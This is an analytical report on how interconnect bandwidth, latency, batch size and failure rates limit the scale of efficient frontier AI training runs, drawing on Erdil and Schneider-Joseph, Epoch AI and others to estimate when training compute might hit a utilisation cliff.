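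If the links stay the same, adding chips still speeds up the run, but by less each time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation then falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so ten times as many GPUs would finish the work about five times as fast.

The four kinds of parallelism cut the work along different dimensions and cost different amounts of communication:

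| Method | What it divides | Data exchanged per training step, across the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | the tokens in a batch | 2 × parameters × (copies of the model − 1) |
| Tensor parallelism | the width of each layer | proportional to batch size, layers and the square root of the number of slices |
| Pipeline parallelism | the stack of layers | 2 × tokens × model width × (stages − 1) |
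| Expert parallelism | the experts in a layer | at most about 2 × tokens × model width × layers |

A training run can be divided among GPUs by using copies of the model, pipeline stages and tensor slices. Each method needs more communication as its number of parts grows, but the size of the cluster is the product of all three numbers, so dividing the run moderately in several ways takes less communication than dividing it heavily in one. Falcon-180B, for example, was trained on 4,096 GPUs using 64 copies, 8 pipeline stages and 8 tensor slices. When a very large cluster grows sixteenfold, the plan that needs the least communication has four times as many tensor slices, twice as many copies and twice as many stages.

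Pipeline parallelism also leaves GPUs idle, because the later stages cannot start until the first tokens reach them. With eight stages and a batch cut into eight pieces, each stage is idle 47% of the time. Cutting the batch into 56 pieces reduces this to 11%. A newer schedule removes the idle time if there are about twice as many pieces as stages. A model with 100 stages then needs about 200 pieces, which leaves few tokens for each GPU to process at once.

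### The smallest slice that keeps a GPU busy

Suppose each GPU holds a *d′* × *d′* slice of each of the block's two parameter matrices and processes *b′* tokens at a time. For each matrix, training needs one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. These six multiplications take 6*d′*²*b′* multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) per GPU.

With tensor parallelism, the GPUs sharing a layer combine their partial results four times per block, and each GPU receives about 2*d′b′* words each time, or 8*d′b′* in total. If a GPU performs *C* MACs per second and receives *B* words per second, the arithmetic takes 6*d′*²*b′*/*C* seconds and the communication takes 8*d′b′*/*B*. Software can overlap the two, so the GPU stays busy as long as communication takes no longer than arithmetic. The times are equal when

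*d′* = 4*C* / 3*B*

The number of tokens cancels out. Faster links let each GPU work on a smaller slice of a layer, so more GPUs can share the layer, while faster arithmetic with the same links requires a larger slice.

The GPU's memory bandwidth sets a minimum for *b′*. For every group of tokens, the GPU has to read the gradients stored for its slice and write them back. It avoids waiting for memory if *b′* is at least *C* divided by the memory bandwidth in one direction.

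Erdil and Schneider-Joseph apply these formulas to whole servers, because the links between servers are the slowest. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* gives these results for servers with eight GPUs:

| GPU | Smallest slice *d′* | Tokens at a time *b′* | Largest efficient three-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 26,700 | 278 | 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| A100 | 16,700 | 401 | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
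| H100 | 26,400 | 591 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The H100 has a lower limit than its predecessor because the server's arithmetic speed tripled while its network and memory bandwidth only doubled.

### From the slice to the largest efficient run

The minimum slice and minimum group of tokens determine how many GPUs can work efficiently on a model. For H100s, the limit is a model of about 13 trillion parameters. One copy fills roughly 9,100 servers, and a batch of 4 million tokens is enough for 34 copies, or about 2.5 million GPUs.

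The number of GPUs a model can use efficiently grows in proportion to its parameters, but the arithmetic needed to train it grows with the square of its parameters, because larger models also need more data. The usual guide is the Chinchilla rule (Hoffmann et al., 2022), which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Each token takes 3 MACs per parameter, so the total is about 60 times the square of the parameter count. At some model size, training takes the full three months even on the largest efficient cluster, and any larger model would take longer or waste GPU time.

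The resulting limit, for a model without experts, is

largest run = (1/960) × [(*b*/*L*) × *C* × time / (*d′*² × *b′*)]² MACs

Here *b* is the batch size in tokens and *L* is the number of blocks. A larger batch gives the GPUs more work to share in each step and reduces the number of steps. Blocks have to run one after another, so extra depth adds waiting and means splitting the batch into smaller pieces. Doubling the batch or halving the depth quadruples the largest efficient run.

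The limit is even more sensitive to network bandwidth. Because *d′* is proportional to bandwidth and the formula raises it to the fourth power, doubling network bandwidth multiplies the limit by 16. Doubling memory bandwidth multiplies it by four. If arithmetic speed doubles and both bandwidths stay the same, the limit falls to a sixteenth of its value. A 20% error in the assumed network bandwidth changes the limit by a factor of about two, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph claim accuracy only to within a factor of 10 to 100.

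They also wrote a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a run among a given number of GPUs. They define the cliff as the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For H100s, the simulated cliff is at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for ordinary models and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for mixture-of-experts models, close to what the formula gives.

### The latency wall

Adding GPUs makes each one's share of a calculation smaller, but some delays do not shrink. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, no matter how small the matrices are. Combining partial results over the network also takes microseconds, so they allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication and its communication.

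A training step goes forward and then backward through the blocks, with two multiplications per block in each direction, and these must run one after another. With 100 blocks, that is 400 multiplications, which take 3.6 milliseconds. The Chinchilla rule calls for 20 training tokens per parameter. With 4 million tokens per batch, there is time for about 2.2 billion steps in three months, enough to train a model with about 440 trillion parameters. Such a run takes roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

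Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the same research, repeats the calculation with 120 layers. The step then lasts 4.3 milliseconds and the largest model has just under 400 trillion parameters, which again implies about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP of training compute. Low bandwidth only makes a run less efficient, so a developer can compensate by buying more GPUs, but getting past the latency limit requires changing the hardware or the training method.

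Efficiency falls well before a run reaches that limit. A schedule that keeps all the GPUs busy takes longer to move each batch through the layers than the fastest possible schedule. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore estimate that latency restricts runs with good utilisation to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a ninth of the limit before rounding.

The maximum size of a run is inversely proportional to the square of the delay, so halving all delays would allow runs four times as large. The 9-microsecond figure looks reasonable for current networks, given that Araujo and colleagues measured 5 to 6.5 microseconds for a tiny message between GPUs.

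### What better interconnects would buy

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated H100s with improved networks to see how far the cliff would move:

| Hypothetical H100 cluster | Cliff without experts | Cliff with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard servers of eight GPUs | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink bandwidth between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
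| NVLink everywhere and ten times shorter delays | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and ten times shorter delays | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

More bandwidth alone raises the limit about twentyfold for models without a mixture of experts, and shorter delays alone raise it fivefold. Together they raise it about 2,500-fold, because improving only one leaves the other as the bottleneck. Once both have improved, making bandwidth unlimited raises the limit by less than another factor of two.

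They conclude that better interconnects may extend efficient training by at most two orders of magnitude, although the combined case in their table gains more than three. They describe that case as perhaps unrealistically optimistic, because delays between GPUs would have to fall to a few times the delay of reading a GPU's own memory. According to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware. Cost may limit training sooner. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP on H100s would have cost over a trillion dollars.

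### From eight GPUs to 72

The baseline of eight GPUs per NVLink domain is out of date. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) lists a GB300's bandwidth to its own memory as 8 TB/s. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) puts the GB300's peak speed at 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, and it is half as fast with 16-bit numbers.

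As an illustration, the table applies Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula to these figures, keeping their batch of 4 million tokens and 100 blocks.

| | Server with 8 H100s | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per GPU, *C* (trillion MACs per second) | 495 | 1,750 |
| Network bandwidth per GPU, *B* (billion words per second) | 25 | 50 |
| *C*/*B* | 19,800 | 35,000 |
| Smallest slice for the whole domain, *d′* | 26,400 | 46,700 |
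| Tokens at a time, *b′* | 591 | 875 |
| Largest efficient three-month run | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

Network bandwidth has fallen relative to arithmetic speed, yet the limit is about 45 times higher. This is because 72 GPUs now share each slice instead of eight, and the limit grows with the square of that number. A run of this size would need about 33 million GB300s, more than twice the number of data-centre GPUs that Fubon Research expects NVIDIA to supply in 2028.

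Enlarging the domain helps only while NVLink is fast enough. When 72 GPUs share a slice of 46,700 numbers a side, each holds a piece about 5,500 a side. The formula gives a minimum of about 5,200 for a GB300 using NVLink, so the rack is close to balanced. In general, a larger domain stops helping tensor parallelism when the number of GPUs reaches the square of the ratio of NVLink bandwidth to network bandwidth. That limit is 81 GPUs for the GB300, whose ratio is nine, and about 44 for Rubin, whose NVLink is a little under seven times as fast as its network. By this measure, tensor parallelism would gain nothing from enlarging a Rubin domain from 72 GPUs to 144 without faster NVLink, though expert parallelism may still benefit.

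### How large a batch can get

The limit depends on the square of the batch size, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this their most important uncertainty. Each training step estimates the gradient by averaging over the batch, and more tokens make the estimate less noisy. Once the estimate is precise enough, extra tokens barely improve the step. The batch size at which returns start to diminish is called the critical batch size.

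In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues proposed that the progress from one training step equals its maximum possible value divided by (1 + *n*/*b*), where *b* is the batch size in tokens and *n* measures the noise in the gradient. A batch of *n* tokens achieves half the maximum and a batch of 2*n* achieves two-thirds, so doubling the batch from *n* to 2*n* takes twice the arithmetic for a third more progress. *n* grows as the model improves, so larger batches become useful later in training.

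Erdil and Schneider-Joseph deduced from this that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so ten times the compute would allow a batch only 1.5 times as large. DeepSeek researchers had reported growth closer to the cube root, which would allow a batch 2.1 times as large. With DeepSeek's rule, the simulated cliff for H100s moves from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought the rule rather optimistic, partly because DeepSeek had trained many of the models on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

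A third estimate came out days before their paper. Zhang and colleagues found a critical batch size of about 17.75 × *D*^0.47 tokens for a run on *D* tokens. Epoch AI calculated that this would put the cliff at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and later experiments mostly support it:

- Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical size directly at the Allen Institute for AI. It followed the same trend in models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. By starting with a small batch and enlarging it during training, they matched an earlier 1-billion-parameter run, with slightly better loss, in 43% fewer steps.
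- *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the effect of batch size on the number of steps hardly depends on the size of the model, but does depend on the number of training tokens.
- *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports training runs on 10.4 billion tokens with different batch sizes. The best loss varied by less than 0.001 for batches from 256,000 to 1 million tokens, and by less than 0.004 up to 2 million.

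Zhang's formula gives a critical size of about 0.9 million tokens for those last runs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the same law with a larger constant, 22.91, which gives 1.2 million. The experiment is consistent with either estimate and suggests that both may be a little low.

Extrapolating to runs thousands of times longer is difficult. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use about 260 trillion tokens, for which Zhang's formula allows a batch of roughly 100 million and the sixth-root rule about 27 million. Nobody has published a test near that scale. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that the cost of experiments has severely limited such research, and that developers who change the batch size during large runs have not explained how they choose their schedules. The evidence favours a cliff well above 10²⁸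 FLOP, but estimates of its position could be off by a factor of ten or more.

### Deeper models and models with experts

Model depth is less well studied. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a curve to the models in Hoffmann's study and found that the number of layers grows as about the 0.27 power of the parameter count. That gives about 120 layers for 400 billion parameters and 300 for 13 trillion. This growth roughly cancels the growth in batch size under their sixth-root rule, so they could treat *b*/*L* as constant. But Hoffmann's team never tested whether those depths were the best choice. If developers can make models wider without making them deeper, both limits rise by orders of magnitude.

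The assumption about experts, by contrast, makes the bandwidth estimate too low. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that each token goes to a single expert per layer, which reduces the bandwidth that expert parallelism needs. In the four open models that Sul and colleagues tested, each token goes to between six and ten experts, and each one requires a separate exchange of data.

The minimum width of an expert's inner layer can be calculated in much the same way as *d′*. A token arrives at an expert as *w* numbers, where *w* is the model width, and the result returns as another *w*. The backward pass repeats both transfers, for 4*w* words in all. If the inner layer has *m* numbers, the forward and backward passes take about 9*wm* MACs. Communication and arithmetic take equal time when *m* = 4*C*/(9*B*), so the inner layer has to be at least that wide to keep the GPU busy.

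For a GB300 with 16-bit arithmetic, the minimum inner layer size is about 1,700 numbers over NVLink and 15,600 over the scale-out network. The experts in the four models have inner layers of 1,024 to 3,072 numbers, so NVLink is roughly fast enough for them. Over the scale-out network, the exchanges would take 5 to 15 times as long as the arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models therefore need a fast domain large enough for a full set of experts, even for training runs far below the utilisation cliff.

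Sul and colleagues' measurements on GB300 racks show the same loss of efficiency as the work gets thinner. They spread the experts in one layer of the model Kimi K2.7 across 64 GPUs and timed the forward pass:

| Tokens per GPU | Time |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2.52 ms |
| 2,048 | 1.29 ms |
| 1,024 | 1.02 ms |

Halving the tokens per GPU from 4,096 to 2,048 halves the time, but halving them again cuts it by only a fifth. A developer who spreads a fixed batch over more GPUs moves down this table, because each GPU gets fewer tokens. The number of GPUs sharing the experts made little difference within the rack. With 2,048 tokens per GPU, the layer took 1.33 ms on 16 GPUs and 1.29 ms on 64.

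The researchers tested software and did not compare the rack with a smaller NVLink domain. Their program overlaps communication with arithmetic more closely than earlier programs. On 512 GPUs in several racks, it raised Cursor's training speed from 761 to 1,070 tokens per second per GPU, a 41% gain on the same links. Existing software often left so much bandwidth unused on these racks that it ran slower than a simple baseline.

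### DeepSeek's slower links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China under US export controls. The H800's NVLink runs at 400 GB/s, counting both directions, compared with the H100's 900 GB/s. The company reported that training took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 of these GPUs, or a little under two months.

Its engineers adapted the model and the software to the network. They limited each token to experts on at most four of the eight servers that shared a set of experts, and sent it to each of those servers only once. NVLink then carried it to the right GPUs. They also reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units to manage communication.

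DeepSeek showed that a skilled team can work around links less than half as fast by giving up some processing capacity and accepting a constraint on the model's design. But the run used only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, several thousand times less than the cliff Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated, so we can't infer from it how well such workarounds would hold up on a million GPUs.

### Training that synchronises rarely

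Developers can also change the training method so that distant groups of GPUs communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, several groups called learners each train their own copy of the model on different data. After a set number of steps, the learners average the changes in their parameters and apply the result to a shared copy. Synchronising every 24 steps instead of every step cuts the total traffic between learners by a factor of 24. A later version sends the model in fragments at different times, which also lowers peak traffic.

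*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which learners don't need to stay in step. Each learner sends fragments of its model to a central program on ordinary processors. That program waits briefly for other learners, averages whatever has arrived and sends back the update. The learners keep training in the meantime, so a broken one doesn't stop the others.

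This bears on another assumption in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, that GPUs never fail. They expected failures at the million-GPU scale to be difficult but probably manageable. Douillard and colleagues simulated clusters in which each chip fails about once a year, and calculated how much of the cluster's time would go into useful steps:

| Chips | One synchronised run | Eight learners |
|---|---|---|
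| 150,000 | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% |

The synchronised run in the table can already continue on fewer chips after a failure. Without that ability, it would reach only 18% on 2.4 million chips. Utilisation drops sharply at close to that number of H100s, so at this failure rate a synchronised run would lose much of its efficiency to faults before bandwidth became the main problem.

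The simulated chips fail more often than Meta's, however. They fail once a year, or every 8,760 hours, while Meta reported one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours. At Meta's rate, 1.2 million GPUs would fail about as often as 220,000 of the simulated chips, and one synchronised run across them would spend between 80% and 88% of its time training.

The method did not noticeably harm the models. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with eight learners and 70.1 with ordinary training. With eight learners, it still averaged 69.8 under simulated failures on 1.2 million chips. The largest model without experts, with 9 billion parameters, and the largest mixture-of-experts model, which used 3.8 billion at a time, both matched ordinary training. The method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

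These tests were small. The trillion-token run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, and the researchers used real machines with only thousands of chips. They argue that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but tested this only up to 9 billion parameters.

DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between copies of the model, so each learner still needs fast internal links. The eight learners in these experiments divided the batch that one run would have used, so the number of sequential steps stayed the same, and so did the latency wall. The method is most useful for joining distant sites and tolerating failures.

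Extra chips can also join a training run partway through. In another test, Douillard and colleagues added learners whenever spare chips became available. With four times the usual number for half of the work, training took 62% of the original time, close to the best possible. Ordinary training with the same chips took 80%.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes synchronisation further by letting the learners' models differ slightly after each exchange. The learners spend more of their time computing, and the resulting models were comparable or nearly equal to those from standard DiLoCo.

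### What larger domains would gain

Most estimates of the benefit of larger scale-up domains come from Lightmatter, which sells optical links for building them. Bernadskiy and colleagues calculated how long it would take to train a mixture-of-experts model with 4.7 trillion parameters on 32,768 GPUs. They compared copper domains of 144 GPUs at 14.4 Tb/s per GPU with optical domains of 512 GPUs at 32 Tb/s per GPU.

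| Experts used per token, out of total | Optical speed-up, copper domain of 144 | Optical speed-up, both domains of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 32 | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 8 of 256 | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |

When both domains have 512 GPUs, they differ only in bandwidth, and the higher bandwidth makes training 1.3 to 1.4 times faster. In the design with 256 experts, Bernadskiy and colleagues' result implies that domain size accounts for another factor of about two, because a domain of 144 GPUs cannot hold all the experts, so their traffic has to cross a scale-out network with a ninth of the bandwidth.

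The layout of the model strongly affects this result. In every case that Lightmatter modelled, one set of experts occupies exactly 512 GPUs, the size of the optical domain. Cursor spread its experts over 32 GPUs in its 512-GPU test, and DeepSeek spread V3's over 64. Layouts like these fit inside an NVL72, so developers who can use them would gain much less from a larger domain. Developers who need more GPUs per set of experts, for larger models or faster steps, would gain more.

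The company's 2026 study concerns running finished models. Madhavan and colleagues simulated prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt before it writes anything. They gave the optical system four times the bandwidth of NVLink and a domain of up to 1,152 GPUs, and compared it with racks of 72 GB300-class GPUs, using a model similar to DeepSeek-R1:

| Prompt length | GPUs | Speed-up with optical links |
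|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 72 | 2.2 times |
| 128,000 tokens | 72 | 1.25 times |
| 128,000 tokens | 288 | 2.9 times |
| 1 million tokens | 72 | 1.04 times |
| 1 million tokens | 1,152 | 2.3 times |

Faster links hardly matter for long prompts on one rack because the prompts require so much arithmetic. They help more when operators spread the work over several racks to answer sooner. For 128,000-token prompts on 288 GPUs, the arithmetic took 14.3 seconds, while communication took 35.5 seconds with copper domains and 2.3 seconds with the optical domain. Short prompts in large batches also benefit, even within a rack, because the GPUs exchange more data per calculation.

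The improvement shrinks when the simulation covers the whole service. Madhavan and colleagues modelled 72 GPUs answering a stream of requests. With optical links, the 1% of users who waited longest got their first word 12 to 20% sooner. But the GPUs that generate the answers were already fully busy, so the total time fell by only 1 to 5%, and each GPU produced 1 to 4% more tokens.

Both studies assume that the optical links work as designed. The 2026 simulation leaves out any extra delay, heat limits and cost. No one has yet published a measurement of the same large model training on domains of different sizes with otherwise identical GPUs.

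## Whether bandwidth will slow the growth of training compute

Larger and faster domains would speed up some training runs, but developers can also add more domains of the present size. The argument that bandwidth will nevertheless slow the growth of training compute has five steps:

1. The arithmetic speed of each chip grows much faster than the bandwidth of the links between chips.
2. Copper, which carries the fastest links, is close to its limit.
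3. Optical links will not replace copper in volume for several years.
4. Developers will therefore use larger clusters less efficiently.
5. Training runs will soon be large enough for this lost efficiency to slow their growth.

The first four steps are at least partly right. The fifth is the weakest, because the largest runs appear to be much smaller than forecasters predicted two years ago.

### How far arithmetic has outgrown the links

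Madhavan and colleagues illustrate the gap with two figures credited to SemiAnalysis. Over ten years, the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs grew by a factor of 2,358, while NVLink bandwidth grew by a factor of only 22. The slide doesn't specify number formats, but the larger figure almost certainly compares speeds in two different formats. NVIDIA advertises 50,000 trillion operations per second for Rubin with 4-bit numbers, which is 2,358 times the P100's 21.2 trillion with 16-bit numbers in 2016.

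When both chips use 16-bit numbers, Rubin performs about 4,000 trillion operations per second, roughly 190 times as many as the P100. On that basis, arithmetic speed has grown about nine times as much as NVLink bandwidth, instead of more than 100 times as much. If software also sends its data in 4-bit form, each link carries four times as many numbers per second as it would in 16-bit form, and the ratio for 4-bit work is about 27.

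Bandwidth sometimes grows faster than computing speed from one chip generation to the next. From Blackwell to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose 1.6 times, while NVLink and scale-out bandwidth both roughly doubled and memory bandwidth rose from about 8 to 22 TB/s. For 16-bit training, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula therefore gives Rubin a limit on efficient runs up to 19 times higher than Blackwell's. For 8-bit training, where Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell, the limit falls slightly. Developers who switch to lower-precision numbers to save time will therefore run short of bandwidth sooner.

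### Copper's limit and the wait for optics

OpenAI's engineers were already worried about copper in 2025. Zebian listed bandwidth, data, power and chip supply as the four limits on scaling AI systems, and expected the size of scale-up domains to "hit a wall". Events since then fit that expectation. The largest NVLink domain on sale still has 72 GPUs, and SemiAnalysis doesn't expect its 144-package successor until 2028. Bandwidth per GPU has more room to grow than domain size, through two-way signalling and extra voltage levels.

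Optical NVLink is unlikely to arrive in volume before 2028, and the planned capacity for optical engines would meet only a small part of demand. Google's optical TPU pods are available now, but they offer much less bandwidth between distant chips.

A delay of two or three years would therefore keep most domains at 72 GPUs until about the end of the decade. This would hurt developers whose experts do not fit in one rack, but it would do less to limit training compute, because the estimated utilisation cliff for 72-GPU racks is about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Even a tenth of that is far above any training run that developers have described.

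### How much efficiency larger clusters lose

In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024), researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University measured how training speed changed as they added accelerators, using up to 2,048 H100s. Returns diminished quickly even with the best hardware settings and the best way to divide the work, and each extra GPU-hour or watt added little speed.

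However, the largest model in the experiments had 70 billion parameters. A developer with more chips usually trains a larger model, which gives each chip more work between exchanges. Meta's own Llama 3.1 model had almost six times as many parameters, and the company trained it on eight times as many GPUs. The experiments show what happens when a cluster grows faster than its model, not when the two grow together.

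Lost efficiency also slows growth without stopping it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that beyond the utilisation cliff, ten times as many GPUs still finish the work about five times as fast. A developer who quadrupled the number of GPUs every year would then multiply training compute by 2.5 to 2.8 a year instead of four. This slowdown would be expensive, but only the latency wall, at about 10³¹ FLOP, is a strict cap on training compute.

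### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then. The table gives the largest run that each constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
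| Power at several sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Supply of chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Bandwidth between sites | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs first and chip supply second. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs 5,000 times as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 27 MW. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double that efficiency, and that runs would last three times as long. The run would then need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 GW. It would also need nearly 20 million chips as fast as an H100. If one company could buy a fifth of the world's supply, factories would have to make about 100 million such chips.

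Developers can draw on more power by training across several sites, so Epoch AI also examined the bandwidth between them. It estimated that if a single 51.2 Tb/s switch joined the data centres, exchanging the gradients of a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds per step, limiting a 300-day run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. It expected more and faster switches to provide 4 to 20 petabits per second between sites by 2030. Meta's 16 to 48 petabits per second between regions is already near or above the top of that range.

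A training run spread over long distances could still be very large. Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km loop of fibre, which a signal takes 110 milliseconds to cross twice. At that rate, a 300-day run could make 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per update, it could reach about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Epoch AI did not count bandwidth inside a data centre among the main constraints on the growth of training compute. The threshold that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated a few months later was well below the size of run that Epoch AI considered feasible for 2030, but developers can exceed it if they accept idle chips. The estimated threshold for 72-GPU racks is already higher than Epoch AI's figure.

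### Longer runs and longer lead times

Epoch AI has since described two reasons why growth may slow, and neither of them is bandwidth.

The first is the length of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the time developers spend training their largest language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A run longer than about nine months is probably a poor use of money, because a developer who started later would have better chips and algorithms. On current trends, runs would reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so growth would then slow unless developers added chips faster.

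The largest efficient training run grows with the square of its duration, so a nine-month run can be nine times as large as a three-month run on the same hardware. Once runs stop getting longer, all further growth has to come from more or faster chips working at once, which need more bandwidth.

The other reason is the time it takes to build. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing hardware adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, building a very large data centre takes two to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors usually want to see returns on one stage before they pay for the next, so longer waits delay every later stage. When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a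 year. At that pace a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits push this back to about 2035.

These delays apply to a company's whole stock of chips. Epoch AI thought individual runs could still grow fivefold a year for one or two more years if developers gave them a larger share of that stock. That share cannot rise forever, and neither can the companies' share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that their stocks have therefore been able to grow faster than the world's. Once these companies hold most of the world's chips, their stocks can grow only as fast as factories produce more.

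The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. If training runs stop getting longer and stay on one site, their compute cannot grow faster than that for long.

### How large training runs are now

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* estimated in November 2024 that data movement would become a barrier to larger training runs in about three years, assuming that the largest run grew 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would now be nearly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

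Anthropic published evidence in December 2026 that many leading models are far smaller. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the training that follows.

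Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If every developer did this, no training run would come near the cliff.

The statement covers "most" of the year's models, so the biggest ones may have used more compute. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although the company cannot see their figures. Other developers' largest runs could therefore be well above 10²⁶ FLOP, but most developers keep the numbers secret.

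Anthropic still plans a bigger model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next flagship by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen safeguards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits that developers could adopt voluntarily, which may slow growth more than any hardware would. Anthropic also has a reason to keep enlarging its models, because its larger models scored better in automated tests for misaligned behaviour when the training after pretraining was similar, though Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary.

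### How many years remain

The table shows how long it would take for training compute to grow to 10²⁸ FLOP, the cliff that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated for H100 servers. The rows give three possible sizes for today's largest run, and the columns give yearly growth. The lowest size is Anthropic's threshold. The other two are estimates by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong. One is a guess for Anthropic's Fable model, and the other is an earlier figure for the largest runs behind 2026 models.

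| Largest run today | 5× a year | 4× a year | 3× a year | 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 years | 3.3 years | 4.2 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.2 years | 2.5 years | 3.2 years | 5.1 years |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.3 years | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |

If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, training runs would reach 10²⁸ FLOP between spring 2028 and spring 2030. The 2024 forecast was late 2027, which would be a few months to more than two years too early. If compute only doubles each year, runs would reach that size between late 2029 and 2033.

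The cliff estimated for 72-GPU racks is much further away. Once training runs reach 10²⁸ FLOP, they need another 3.2 years to get to the cliff if compute quadruples each year, or 6.5 years if it doubles. Starting from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they would get there in about 2032 with quadrupling and 2038 with doubling. Operators will have replaced today's racks several times by then, so the estimate mainly shows that current links will not soon stop the growth of training compute.

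Fourfold annual growth in training compute is itself doubtful. The largest sites are now growing only about 3.3-fold a year, OpenAI's stock of compute grew 2.2-fold, and developers who follow Kaplan's reasoning might not enlarge individual training runs at all.

### Memory, model size and serving speed

Nesov argues that scale-up domains matter most after training, when the model answers users. To produce each token, the chips read from their fast memory the model's parameters and the KV cache, which stores data about the conversation. When many users send requests at once, the model uses nearly all of its experts, so the chips must read almost the whole model on every pass.

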